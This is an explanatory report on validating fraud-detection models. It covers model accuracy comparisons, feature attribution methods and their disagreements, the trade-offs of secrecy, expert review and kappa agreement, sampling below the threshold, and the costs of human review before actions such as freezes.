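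On Krishnamoorthy's 24 real datasets, the average area under the ROC curve was 0.9094 for LightGBM, 0.9080 for the EBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost. LightGBM and XGBoost are both gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. RuleFit, a much more compact model with an average of 133 rules and terms, reached 0.9003. On this evidence, replacing LightGBM with the EBM's curves lowers the area by only about 0.001, and replacing it with RuleFit's short list of rules lowers it by about 0.01. But models with nearly equal areas could still differ in accuracy among the highest-scoring payments.

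The EBM does less well in *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. The tuned and combined versions of LightGBM scored 1532, and those of the EBM scored 1292. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means LightGBM would win about 80% of comparisons. With default settings, LightGBM scored 1206 and the EBM 1202, so LightGBM gained far more from tuning and combining. Elo doesn't reflect the margin of a win, which may explain part of the conflict with Krishnamoorthy's results.

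Boosted trees are also no longer the most accurate alternative. In a later leaderboard of 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), a developer's technical report, a newer model called Kumo-Tabular has an Elo of 1,957, compared with 1,410 for tuned LightGBM. It may not keep that lead on millions of payments that each need a score in a fraction of a second. Additive models are probably at a further disadvantage because fraud datasets are large. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a review of 143 papers, found that neither type of model was consistently better, but neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets.

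In *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026) tested the EBM on the public card dataset with 492 frauds. Its ROC area was 0.983, against 0.977 for XGBoost. The EBM had 92% precision and 76% recall, while XGBoost had 81% precision and 82% recall. At those rates, XGBoost would catch about 29 more of the 492 frauds and raise about 63 more false alarms, so the result depends on the thresholds as much as on the models. Fazel and colleagues used the 18 inputs that the EBM had ranked highest, which may have helped it. Their cross-validation also trained models on payments made after the test payments as well as before them.

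Reviewers can understand a model's reasons only if they understand its inputs. To protect privacy, 28 of the 30 inputs in the same dataset are anonymous mathematical combinations of the original ones. In one fraud that Fazel and colleagues explain, an input called V14 contributed most to the model's prediction. A fraud expert can't confirm or dispute that reason without knowing what V14 represents.

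Readable models seem to perform almost as well as opaque ones on average, but an organisation can't assume the same of its own data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared seven readable classification methods on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking, even after accounting for the characteristics of the data. The organisation therefore has to train a readable model alongside the opaque one and compare them at the same number of alerts. If the opaque model catches 82 of every 100 frauds and the readable one 80, managers can estimate how much the two extra missed frauds would cost and decide whether being able to read the model is worth that amount.

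Developers can also combine readable rules with an opaque score. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues describe a French bank's cheque-fraud system in which the rules raise alerts and staff use the score to choose which to investigate first. When staff have time to spare, the system can also flag cheques that score very high but match no rule. These alerts take longer to investigate because they come without a reason, and if they become too common, the developers derive new rules from recent cases.

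On three months of test data, the model caught 56 of 72 frauds and raised 940 false alarms. That is about 11 alerts a day, within the 30 the bank's staff could handle. Three of the paper's four authors worked for the firm behind the rule-finding method, so an independent test would be useful.

### Dividing a score between its inputs

A validator with access to a random forest can inspect every tree, but nobody can follow hundreds of them at once. A feature attribution gives each input one number for how much it contributed to the model's output in a particular case. The best-known way to calculate these numbers uses Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

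Suppose a model gives an ordinary payment a score of 0.02. A new device alone raises the score to 0.10, a high amount alone raises it to 0.06, and both together raise it to 0.30. The device raises the score by 0.08 if it is added first (0.10 − 0.02) and by 0.24 if it is added after the amount (0.30 − 0.06). The device's Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.16. The amount raises the score by 0.04 if it is added first and by 0.20 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.12. The two Shapley values add up to the whole rise of 0.28.

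With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could be added. For input i out of n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score when the model has only those inputs. For a model with 111 inputs, there are about 10³³ such sets for each input, so practical methods need a shortcut.

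Shapley values are easy to misread. In the example, most of the rise comes from the two signals occurring together. Separately, they would add only 0.08 and 0.04, and the method divides the remaining 0.16 equally between them. The values also don't predict how the score would change if an input changed. If the amount were ordinary, the score would fall by 0.20, from 0.30 to 0.10, although the amount's Shapley value is only 0.12.

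The result also depends on what the case is compared with. The example uses an ordinary payment, but an analyst may want to know why this payment scores higher than others in the review band. If most of those also come from new devices, the device will get a much smaller share.

### Why explainers disagree

TreeSHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter are three common tools for producing attributions, and they work differently.

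TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for models made of decision trees. According to *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026), it uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values efficiently under a specified formulation, which includes a rule for treating missing inputs. One version fills in a missing input with values from reference payments. Another follows both branches wherever the tree splits on that input and weights them by the number of training cases in each. A validator needs to know which version the developers used. For boosted trees, the values are often in log-odds, in which case they can't be read as percentage points of probability.

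LIME can explain a payment's score without access to the model's inner workings. It makes altered copies of the payment, has the model score them, and fits a simple linear formula to those scores, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Because LIME creates the copies at random, running it again can produce a different explanation.

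TreeInterpreter follows the payment down each tree. At every split, it credits the change in the average prediction to the input tested there. It then averages these credits over all the trees. An input's credit therefore depends partly on whether the trees test it early or late.

The table applies all three to the invented payment, assuming that both signals are rare and, for TreeInterpreter, that there is only one tree.

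| Method | New device | High amount | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, compared with an ordinary payment | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| TreeInterpreter, tree tests the device first | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| TreeInterpreter, tree tests the amount first | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| LIME, almost no weight on copies with neither signal | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The tools calculated all of these results correctly, but each tool measures something slightly different. An analyst who sees only one result cannot tell that another tool could have identified the other input as the main reason for the score.

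Explainers also give different results on working fraud models. *How can I choose an explainer?* applied all three tools to the merchant's random forest and kept the six largest contributions for each payment. Across the experiment, LIME's explanations included only 34 of the 111 available inputs, compared with 89 for SHAP (in its TreeSHAP version) and 107 for TreeInterpreter. One input appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, whereas TreeInterpreter's most common input appeared in 45.3%.

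For the same payment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of the inputs they selected, or about three out of six. LIME shared 41.0% with SHAP and 23.5% with TreeInterpreter. Two random selections of six inputs would share only about 5%, so the tools were clearly detecting some of the same things. The measure may exaggerate the disagreement, because a tiny difference in contribution can decide which input takes the last place on a list. Even so, LIME and TreeInterpreter typically had only one or two inputs in common.

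An organisation should choose its explainer and settings before anyone looks at disputed cases. Otherwise, it could try several combinations and keep the explanation that sounds most respectable. For LIME, the researchers fixed the random seed and used 5,000 altered copies per payment. A validator can test how much such choices matter by changing the seed and counting how often the main reasons change.

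Explanations also take time to compute. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a card-fraud system at a European bank that has 200 milliseconds to prepare the inputs, score the payment and produce the explanation. The paper's figures imply about 3,900 alerts a day among 4.2 million payments, so if only flagged payments need an explanation, the bank could skip that step for more than 99.9% of payments. An additive model needs no separate explanation step, because it already calculates each input's contribution when it scores the payment.

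### Faithful explanations of wrong scores

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its score. A faithful explanation can still accompany a false alarm. If an honest customer uses a new phone to buy an expensive sofa, "new device, high amount" is the true reason for the high score, but it is not evidence of theft. If the model's labels came from disputes, its explanations may describe first-party misuse as well as theft.

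To test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, a validator can take the inputs with the largest attributions and replace them with ordinary values. If the explanation is faithful, this should lower the score more than replacing other inputs does. Such tests can't show whether a payment was fraudulent, so somebody has to check facts outside the model, for example by phoning the customer.

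Faithful explanations are still useful when the model is wrong, because they can reveal why. Sharma found an example in PaySim, a simulated dataset of mobile payments. A model using the sender's account balances reached an average precision of 0.998, which was suspiciously high. The change in the sender's balance matched the amount of the payment to within one currency unit in 99.45% of frauds but only 21.3% of legitimate payments. Real fraud is unlikely to follow such a pattern, and Sharma concluded that the simulator had created it. A fraud expert who saw the balances at the top of every explanation would probably have been suspicious too.

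Sharma removed the sender's balances altogether because, if only the input that measured the mismatch had been deleted, the model could have reconstructed it from the balances and the amount. A validator who deletes a suspect input should check whether other inputs can replace it.

Explanations in fluent prose can be even less reliable, because they may not describe the model's reasoning at all. Sharma gave a language model the transaction details, the classifier's score and main attributions, and information about related accounts and similar past cases, then asked for a verdict with written reasons. On a balanced sample of difficult cases, the language model was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the classifier alone. When the two disagreed, the language model was usually wrong, and it gave a coherent rationale for every one of these errors.

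### Vendor scores and reason codes

A bank or merchant that buys its fraud model may receive only a score and a few reason codes, which are standard phrases such as "device not seen before" or "unusual amount". Vendors can produce these codes by taking the inputs with the largest attributions and matching each to a phrase. Any weakness in the attribution method therefore affects the codes too. The codes also leave out detail, because several inputs may share a phrase and the buyer can't see how much each code contributed to the score.

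The buyer can still test the scores against known outcomes. If the vendor allows test cases, the buyer can also change one input at a time and see how the score changes. But the buyer can't check for leakage, find out what data the model was trained on, or see which inputs the model ignores. Validating such a model takes other methods, which are part of approving the whole system.

A vendor's model may be more accurate because a vendor that serves thousands of merchants can recognise a stolen card that a single merchant has never seen. Hiding the model does not make it more accurate, but the buyer may have to choose between the vendor's extra information and a model it can examine.

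### What each audience needs to see

An organisation can show different details to different people. Validators need the most, including the full list of inputs, the source of the labels, the model itself and the settings of any explainer. A confidentiality agreement can protect these details, so fear of leaks is a poor reason to withhold them from validators.

Fraud analysts deciding whether an order is genuine need information about that case, but not the model's exact thresholds or curves. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, analysts saw six contributions to the model's score described in plain language, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. Some evidence suggests that this doesn't improve their decisions.

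Affected customers need a reason they can respond to, whether or not the law gives them a right to one. Someone told that "the delivery address does not match our records" can explain that they have moved, but an attribution such as "New device: 0.16" gives them nothing to dispute. Nesvijevskaia and colleagues add that courts need concrete facts and that TRACFIN, the French anti-money-laundering authority, expects reasons for reports of suspicious transfers. An attribution can help an investigator find such facts, but it can't replace them.

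The public has a claim to know about the models that public agencies use, since people can't get their benefits from another provider. An agency could publish the purpose of its model, the kinds of data it uses, its error rates for different groups and the share of decisions reversed on appeal. None of this would reveal how to get a particular false claim approved.

### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

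The usual argument for secrecy is that fraudsters will use whatever they learn. At the bank that Nesvijevskaia and colleagues studied, only three people knew the exact alert rules, to avoid leaks to fraudsters. The concern is reasonable, because a thief who knows that checks start at €500 can avoid them by spending €490. Telling honest customers what to change so that a payment goes through would be the most helpful explanation for them, but it would also be the most useful one to a thief.

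Keeping a model's rules secret does not prevent fraud, because fraudsters can discover the rules by testing them. If a bank refuses payments above a secret limit between €0 and €1,000, a thief who halves the range with each attempt can find the limit to the nearest euro in ten attempts. But each attempt risks losing a stolen card, and a model that combines a hundred inputs is much harder to map than a single limit. Secrecy therefore still makes fraud slower and more expensive, which may be all the bank expects.

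A stronger reply is that some inputs are harder for a fraudster to change than others. A fraudster can easily reduce the amount of a transaction, but acquiring an account with five years of normal activity is difficult. Revealing that the model considers the age of an account therefore helps fraudsters much less than revealing the exact amount that triggers a check. A model that works only while its inputs stay secret is also fragile, like the models that relied too heavily on two inputs in Pombal and colleagues' simulation.

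Secrecy has drawbacks too. When only three people know the rules, few others can notice a mistake in them. The bank's fraud work involved several teams that needed a shared understanding of what made a cheque suspicious, which is harder to achieve when the rules are hidden from them. Secrecy also prevents honest customers from avoiding false alarms, for instance by telling the bank before they make a large purchase abroad.

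Nesvijevskaia and colleagues report the precaution but do not measure how much fraud a leak would cause, so the size of the danger is uncertain. There is a good case for keeping exact thresholds and the weights of easily changed inputs secret, but a weak one for hiding the general kinds of data a model uses, and a weaker one for hiding its error rates. An organisation can limit what thieves learn from individual refusals by giving a general reason at first and a specific one only after the customer has proved their identity. If it also sends a random share of payments below the threshold to analysts, even a thief who knows the threshold can't be sure of avoiding a check.

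## Having fraud experts examine the model

Fraud experts know things that are not in the test results or the model's explanations, such as how thieves usually empty an account or how long a bank takes to learn that a card is stolen. They can use this knowledge to find faults that developers have overlooked. But experts also make mistakes, so their review needs as much planning as the statistical tests.

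Experts can help before there is a model to review. The Dutch Banking Association's *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, a white paper on detecting money laundering, recommends that developers design the inputs with analysts, who know what they look at in an investigation, and with risk and compliance staff, who know which risks the model has to cover. According to O'Reilly's *Machine Learning and Fraud Modeling*, analysts at Fraud Sciences, an early fraud-detection company that PayPal bought in 2008, had to suggest a new input after each fraud they investigated, or at least choose the main reasons for their verdict from a list. Those reasons then became inputs to the model.

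### Four questions about the model

The expert needs a list of the inputs in plain language, the model's curves or feature attributions, and a set of past cases with known outcomes. The review then covers four questions:

1. Does each input exist at the moment of decision?
2. Does each input move the score in a plausible direction?
3. Does the model catch the fraud schemes that investigators know about?
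4. Do its worst errors have causes that a person can understand?

To answer the first question, the expert notes who records each input, when they record it, and whether the value can change afterwards. "Disputes on this card" is a legitimate input if it counts only disputes received before the payment, but it reveals the outcome if it counts every dispute in today's records. The expert also checks why values are missing. If investigators fill in a field only after opening a case, the model can use a blank as a sign that nobody has investigated the customer. Some organisations fill gaps with a code such as 9999, and *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018) points out that an expert can mistake the code for a real value.

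For the second question, the expert should write down whether they expect each input to raise or lower the score before seeing the model's curves, because almost any pattern seems reasonable once someone has thought of an explanation. A surprising direction is not always a fault. If scores rise with the age of an account, for example, thieves may be buying old accounts that their owners have stopped using, and the expert can check this by looking at the cases.

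The direction of an input's effect can also differ between types of fraud. In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, researchers showed five fraud experts the explanations for a model of sick-leave insurance fraud. The model used several "strategies" to detect fraud, which the researchers could not see when they averaged each input's effect over all cases. The experts also mistook the correlations in the explanations for causes. For example, such a model might give high scores to claims from one employer because investigators had checked that employer more often.

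To answer the third question, the expert needs a list of known schemes with several past examples of each. The expert then counts how many examples of each scheme score above the threshold used in practice. For example, a model with an overall recall of 80% might catch 760 of 800 payments with stolen cards, 38 of 150 account takeovers and 2 of 50 applications in false names. This model misses almost all applications in false names, even though its overall recall looks acceptable.

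Somebody has to assign the missed cases to schemes by hand. The Dutch Banking Association advises against using the model's explanations for this, because the score of a missed case is too low to reflect the suspicious behaviour. When a scheme is too new or rare to have past examples, the expert can invent test cases, but these test only whether the model recognises the scheme as the expert imagines it. Aylmer (2025), in *Navigating the Complexity of Models and Model Validation in Financial Crimes*, notes that validators of money-laundering models rely more on such scenarios than validators of fraud models do, because the latter have plenty of recorded events.

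To answer the fourth question, the expert reads the legitimate cases with the highest scores and the frauds with the lowest scores. *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops* (2022) describes a procedure for investigating errors in a system that checks statistical data. When users report a problem that the model missed, a team of business experts and data scientists looks at similar cases in the training data, the inputs that contributed to the model's decision, and simple rules that approximate the model's logic.

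A fraud model's most extreme errors may come from wrong labels, faulty inputs, or honest behaviour that looks like theft. Some of the worst "false alarms" will turn out to be frauds that nobody recorded. Ten errors with the same cause are worth correcting, but a single strange case may not be. The expert should not use these cases to estimate an error rate, because the most extreme errors are not a fair sample.

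### The shortcut in PaySim

The false pattern Sharma found in PaySim shows how statistics, transparency and knowledge of fraud work together. PaySim contains 6,362,620 simulated mobile payments, 8,213 of them fraudulent. The change in the sender's balance matched the payment amount in nearly all the frauds but only about a fifth of the legitimate payments. When Sharma removed the sender's balances, which the model could have used to reconstruct the match, average precision fell from 0.998 to 0.7677.

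The statistics showed that something was wrong but did not fully explain it. A matching balance is a poor sign of fraud by itself, because about 1.35 million legitimate payments also match. Flagging every match would give a precision of only 0.6%, so the model must have combined the match with something else. One likely candidate is whether the payment equals the sender's whole opening balance. *Explainable Fraud Detection with Deep Symbolic Classification* (Visbeek, Acar and den Hengst, 2023) reports that a rule flagging all such payments is exceptionally accurate on PaySim.

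With a transparent model, reviewers can see that the high scores come from the balances, but they need knowledge of payments to judge whether the pattern would hold in real life. A fraud expert might accept it at first, since thieves do empty accounts. But real thieves also run into transfer limits, make small test payments and leave money behind, so the expert should be suspicious of a pattern that covers more than 99% of frauds. Asking about timing would immediately reveal part of the problem, because the balance after a payment does not exist when the bank has to decide.

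Reading the dataset's documentation would have been even quicker. A copy on Baselight, a data-sharing site, explains that detected frauds are cancelled and warns against using any of the four balance columns, including the recipient's. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) repeats the warning. Sharma kept the recipient's balances because they did not show the same nearly perfect link with fraud. But if the money from a cancelled payment never arrives, the recipient's closing balance could still reveal that the payment was fraudulent, so even 0.7677 may be too high. Sharma's paper is a single-author preprint and tested the models on one random split of the data.

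The cause of the pattern is also uncertain. Sharma attributes it to the simulator. According to Visbeek and colleagues, PaySim's creators deny that they generated fraud by such a rule and attribute the pattern to the cancellations instead. But a cancelled payment should leave the sender's balance unchanged, and in nearly all of the frauds the balance changed by almost exactly the full amount.

An expert's approval of a model can be misleading. Visbeek and colleagues trained a model on PaySim that reduces to one rule. It flags a transfer if the recipient's recorded balances are both zero and the amount is at or near the highest of the recipient's last seven payments. The researchers took the zero balances to mean that the recipient used another bank. A senior fraud expert at a large international bank found the rule logical, because money is harder to recover from another bank and criminals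 adjust their amounts to avoid detection.

The expert was explaining the behaviour of criminals simulated by PaySim. If PaySim cancels frauds before the money arrives, the zero balances could result from the cancellation rather than from the involvement of another bank. The researchers acknowledge that findings from PaySim may not reflect current fraud.

It would have been more useful to ask which schemes the rule catches. The rule detects no fraudulent cash withdrawals, which make up 4,116 of PaySim's 8,213 frauds, so it probably could not reach the 67% recall the paper reports unless the test set contained an unusually large share of transfers.

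### Sampling below the threshold

Experts can investigate a random sample of the cases that the model did not flag, to look for frauds that nobody has recorded and that are therefore missing from the model's known errors. Banks also do this in money-laundering monitoring, where they call it below-the-line sampling. It is especially useful there because laundering seldom has a victim who will complain to the bank.

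Suppose, as an illustration, that a model leaves 900,000 cases unflagged in a month. Experts review 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and find two frauds. The estimated number of missed frauds is

900,000 × 2 / 1,000 = 1,800

but the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 500 to 6,500. An exact calculation gives a similar upper limit and a lower limit of about 220. If the model caught 4,000 frauds in the same month, its recall could be anywhere from 38% to 89% on the Wilson interval.

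Reviewing more cases narrows the interval, and so does reviewing more of those near the threshold, where missed frauds are likely to be most common. The experts can split the unflagged cases into groups by score, estimate the missed frauds in each group and add the results:

missed frauds = N₁ × (x₁ / n₁) + N₂ × (x₂ / n₂)

Here N is the number of cases in a group, n the number reviewed and x the number of frauds found. In the table, the 50,000 cases just below the threshold form one group and the other 850,000 form the second. Every row gives the same estimate of 1,800 missed frauds. The last two intervals combine separate Wilson intervals for the two groups.

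| Cases reviewed | Frauds found | 95% interval for missed frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from all unflagged cases | 2 | 500 to 6,500 |
| 3,000 from all unflagged cases | 6 | 800 to 3,900 |
| 1,000 near the threshold, 2,000 lower | 36 and 0 | 1,300 to 3,600 |
| 2,500 near the threshold, 500 lower | 90 and 0 | 1,500 to 8,300 |

For the same 3,000 reviews, moderately heavier sampling near the threshold makes the interval about a quarter narrower. Sampling almost entirely near the threshold makes it wider, because even if the experts find no fraud in 500 low-scoring cases, there could still be about 6,500 frauds among all 850,000 such cases. The experts also have to calculate each group's estimate separately. Pooling the third row's results and multiplying 36 out of 3,000 by 900,000 would give 10,800 missed frauds.

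These intervals are valid only if every verdict is correct, but the Dutch Banking Association warns that sampled cases often get a quicker review than real alerts, for example without contacting the client. If quick reviews detect only half of the frauds, the true number is about twice the estimate. False positives matter just as much when fraud is so rare. If an expert mistakes one in 500 honest cases for fraud, a sample of 1,000 would produce about two false frauds, which would double the estimate in the first row. Every fraud found in the sample therefore deserves a full investigation.

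### Judging cases without the score

An expert who knows that a case scored low will probably look less hard for fraud in it. If so, the review will seem to confirm the model even when the model is wrong. The organisation should therefore mix flagged and unflagged cases, and hide each case's score, the model's explanation and any sign of why the case was selected. The expert should see the score and explanation only after recording a verdict and the reasons for it. The most useful cases to discuss with the developers are those where the expert's verdict differs from the model's score.

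The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar arrangement for real decisions. Its model scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, and refers those at high risk of fraud to staff. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff also receive a control group of other requests, and they do not see a risk rating or learn that the model made the referral. The campaign group Foxglove similarly says in *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* that caseworkers receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring requests.

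DWP says its model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random control group. Hiding the score makes that comparison more credible, because staff who knew which requests the model had scored as high-risk might have refused more of them for that reason alone. But the referrals have to include enough ordinary cases, because if 95% were high-risk, staff could treat the referral itself as a warning.

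### Measuring agreement between experts

If experts often disagree about cases, one expert's verdict is not a reliable standard for judging the model. Two or more experts should therefore review at least some of the cases independently. How often they agree is easy to calculate but can be misleading, because two people who call nearly everything legitimate will agree most of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement between two experts:

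κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two experts judge 200 cases. They agree that 30 are fraudulent and 140 are legitimate. Only the first expert calls another 20 fraudulent, and only the second calls the remaining 10 fraudulent. They therefore agree on 170 cases, or 85%. The first expert calls 25% of the cases fraudulent and the second 20%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

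Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Every case needs the same number of verdicts, but different experts can review different cases. For each case, the method calculates the share of pairs of experts who agree. If three of five experts say "fraud" and two say "legitimate", four of the ten pairs agree, or 40%. The method averages this share over all cases and corrects the average for chance in the same way, using the overall proportion of each verdict.

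Suppose five experts all call 10 cases fraudulent and 70 legitimate, and split three to two in favour of fraud on another 20. Average agreement is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.88. Overall, 22% of the verdicts are "fraud", so chance agreement is 0.22² + 0.78² = 0.657, and kappa is 0.65.

Kappa tends to be low when fraud is rare, even if the experts seldom disagree. For example, two experts might review 1,000 unflagged cases and agree that two are fraudulent and 990 are legitimate, while each calls four more fraudulent that the other calls legitimate. They would agree on 99.2% of the cases, but kappa would be only 0.33. The low value is reasonable, because they would have named ten suspicious cases between them and agreed on only two. Since kappa depends on how common fraud is, a kappa from a random sample is not comparable with one from the review band.

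High agreement doesn't prove the experts are right. If both experts followed only the model's score, kappa would be 1 and their verdicts would add no information to the model's. Experts who trained together may also share the same mistaken beliefs about fraud.

### How experts go wrong

Hindsight makes fraud look more obvious than it was. Someone who knows that a payment was fraudulent will notice the new device and the unusual delivery address, and may conclude that the model should have caught it. If 15 of 20 missed frauds came from new devices, a rule that flags every new device would catch those 15, but if 5% of 900,000 honest payments also come from new devices, it would raise 45,000 false alarms. Experts should therefore see only what was known at the time of each payment, and should examine frauds alongside honest cases with similar features.

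Experts also tend to recognise the schemes they have investigated before. Those are largely schemes that earlier systems flagged or victims reported, so both the expert and the model may misclassify a new scheme as ordinary behaviour. Drawing cases at random helps because it prevents experts from choosing familiar kinds of case. The Dutch Banking Association also suggests using models that need no labels to search for unusual behaviour, though it warns that most unusual behaviour is innocent.

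The most serious problem arises when the labels come from the experts' own past decisions. Suppose 1% of customers commit fraud in each of two groups of 10,000. Investigators distrust the first group, so they check 2,000 of its members but only 400 of the second group's. They will find about 20 frauds in the first group and four in the second. A model trained on these records, with unchecked customers counted as honest, will estimate that the first group is five times as risky. If the same investigators then review the model, they may find its scores reasonable because the scores match their existing suspicions.

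Counting frauds per check instead of per customer reveals the mistake in this example, because the rate is 1% in both groups. This comparison works only if the investigators chose whom to check at random within each group. In real records they have usually picked the most suspicious cases, so a new random sample is more reliable.

### When experts and models disagree

At DWP, blind decisions by staff helped to reveal a fault in a model already in use. The model referred requests from some age groups more often than requests from applicants aged 35 to 44, but a smaller share of those referrals proved correct. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, even though staff were no more likely to refuse the referred requests from non-UK nationals. DWP decided to retrain the model. However, DWP counts a referral as correct when staff refuse the payment, so any mistakes by staff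 also affect this measure.

Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether experts can tell which scores are wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-maltreatment hotline. They were less likely to follow the model's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews several studies in which people usually misjudged when to depart from an algorithm's advice. The hotline staff may have done better because they had information about a family that the model did not have.

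In Senegal, tax inspectors chose half of the year's audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less tax evasion, according to the summary in the World Bank's research repository. A working-paper version by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, puts the figure at 89%, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Cases the algorithm chose were also 17 or 18 percentage points less likely to be audited. If inspectors put less effort into cases they had not chosen, part of the gap reflects their behaviour rather than the quality of the algorithm's choices.

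Expert judgement can also make a biased system worse. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, selected students for checks with simple rules based on type of education, age and distance from their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that these rules contributed to indirect discrimination. DUO used the rules only for the initial screening. A report quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* says it was already clear in 2010 that, for home visits, staff mainly chose vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. This did not lead to a change in the risk profile. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that later data from the Dutch statistics agency suggested the bias was even stronger than investigators had first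 thought.

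## Deciding which cases a person reviews before action

Even when fraud scores are well tested, an organisation has to decide, for each action and each range of scores, whether a person should review the case first. A 10% chance of fraud may justify asking a customer for a code sent to their phone, but it is a poor reason to freeze the account that receives their wages.

### Speed, harm and reversal

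The table compares six common actions. The entries are typical, and they vary between payment systems and between customers.

| Action | Speed | Harm if wrong | Ease of reversal | Best place for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Immediate | A thief gets money or goods | Hard once the money has moved on | Before approval, for doubtful cases |
| Ask for more authentication | Seconds to minutes | Short delay, sometimes a lost sale | Easy: the customer passes the check | Helping customers who can't pass it |
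| Hold | Immediate, for minutes or days | A late payment | Easy while the hold lasts | During the hold |
| Refuse | Immediate | From a small nuisance to the loss of a benefit | Easy for a purchase, slow for an application | Before refusal, if the customer has no alternative |
| Freeze an account | Immediate, often for days | No money for rent or food | Easy to lift, but the harm remains | Before the freeze, or within hours |
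| Open an investigation | Days or weeks | Intrusive questions, lasting suspicion | Staff can close it, but the record may remain | Before it opens and throughout |

An unnecessary request for authentication usually takes an honest customer less than a minute, so it makes little sense for a person to approve each request. But authentication also stops honest customers who have lost their phones, and it doesn't stop a scam in which a thief talks the account holder into paying, because the account holder can pass the check.

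A freeze is much more serious, because staff can lift it in seconds but can't undo a missed rent payment. A single decision can have even longer effects in Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) describes rules under which a bank that marks its own customer as involved in fraud must reject all that customer's Pix payments, incoming and outgoing, except returns. The mark lasts five years. A September 2026 rule lets the customer contest it and get a decision within seven days, but even a week without Pix payments could do a lot of damage.

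The system can hold a suspicious payment automatically, and a person can then decide whether to release it, refuse it or freeze the account. This often addresses the main argument against involving a person, which is that a thief can empty an account before anyone reads the alert. A hold is also easier to reverse than a refusal or a freeze. If the system has to freeze the account itself, a person should review the freeze within hours, without waiting for the customer to complain.

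### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose, as an illustration, that a missed fraud costs a firm 300, a wrongful refusal costs it 60 and a review costs it 5. If p is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, the two automatic options have these expected costs:

approve: 300p

refuse: 60(1 − p)

They are equal when 300p = 60 − 60p, which gives p = 60/360, or 16.7%. Without reviewers, the firm would approve payments below that probability and refuse those above it.

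If the reviewer makes no mistakes, a review costs 5 whatever the value of p. Review is cheaper than approval when 5 is less than 300p, which means p is above 1.7%. It is cheaper than refusal when 5 is less than 60(1 − p), which means p is below 91.7%. The firm should then review every case with p between those limits.

Real reviewers miss frauds and refuse honest customers. In the merchant study by Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts who could see the fraud score caught 49.3% of frauds and wrongly refused 12% of legitimate payments. At those rates, the expected cost of a review includes the 50.7% of frauds that the reviewer approves and the 12% of honest customers whom the reviewer refuses:

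5 + 0.507 × 300p + 0.12 × 60(1 − p) = 12.2 + 144.9p

Review is cheaper than approval when 12.2 + 144.9p < 300p, or 12.2 < 155.1p, so p must be above 7.9%. Review is cheaper than refusal when 12.2 + 144.9p < 60 − 60p, or 204.9p < 47.8, so p must be below 23.3%.

| Probability of fraud | Approve | Refuse | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer with the merchant's error rates | Cheapest option with the second reviewer |
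|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 | 59.4 | 5 | 13.6 | Approve |
| 5% | 15.0 | 57.0 | 5 | 19.4 | Approve |
| 10% | 30.0 | 54.0 | 5 | 26.7 | Review |
| 16.7% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5 | 36.4 | Review |
| 20% | 60.0 | 48.0 | 5 | 41.2 | Review |
| 30% | 90.0 | 42.0 | 5 | 55.7 | Refuse |
| 60% | 180.0 | 24.0 | 5 | 99.1 | Refuse |

For other costs and error rates, let M be the cost of a missed fraud, W the cost of a wrongful refusal, c the cost of a review, t the share of frauds the reviewer catches and f the share of legitimate cases the reviewer refuses. A review pays when

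(c + fW) / (tM + fW) < p < ((1 − f)W − c) / ((1 − t)M + (1 − f)W)

If the left side is larger than the right, no case is worth reviewing. In the illustration, this happens once a review costs more than 18.65.

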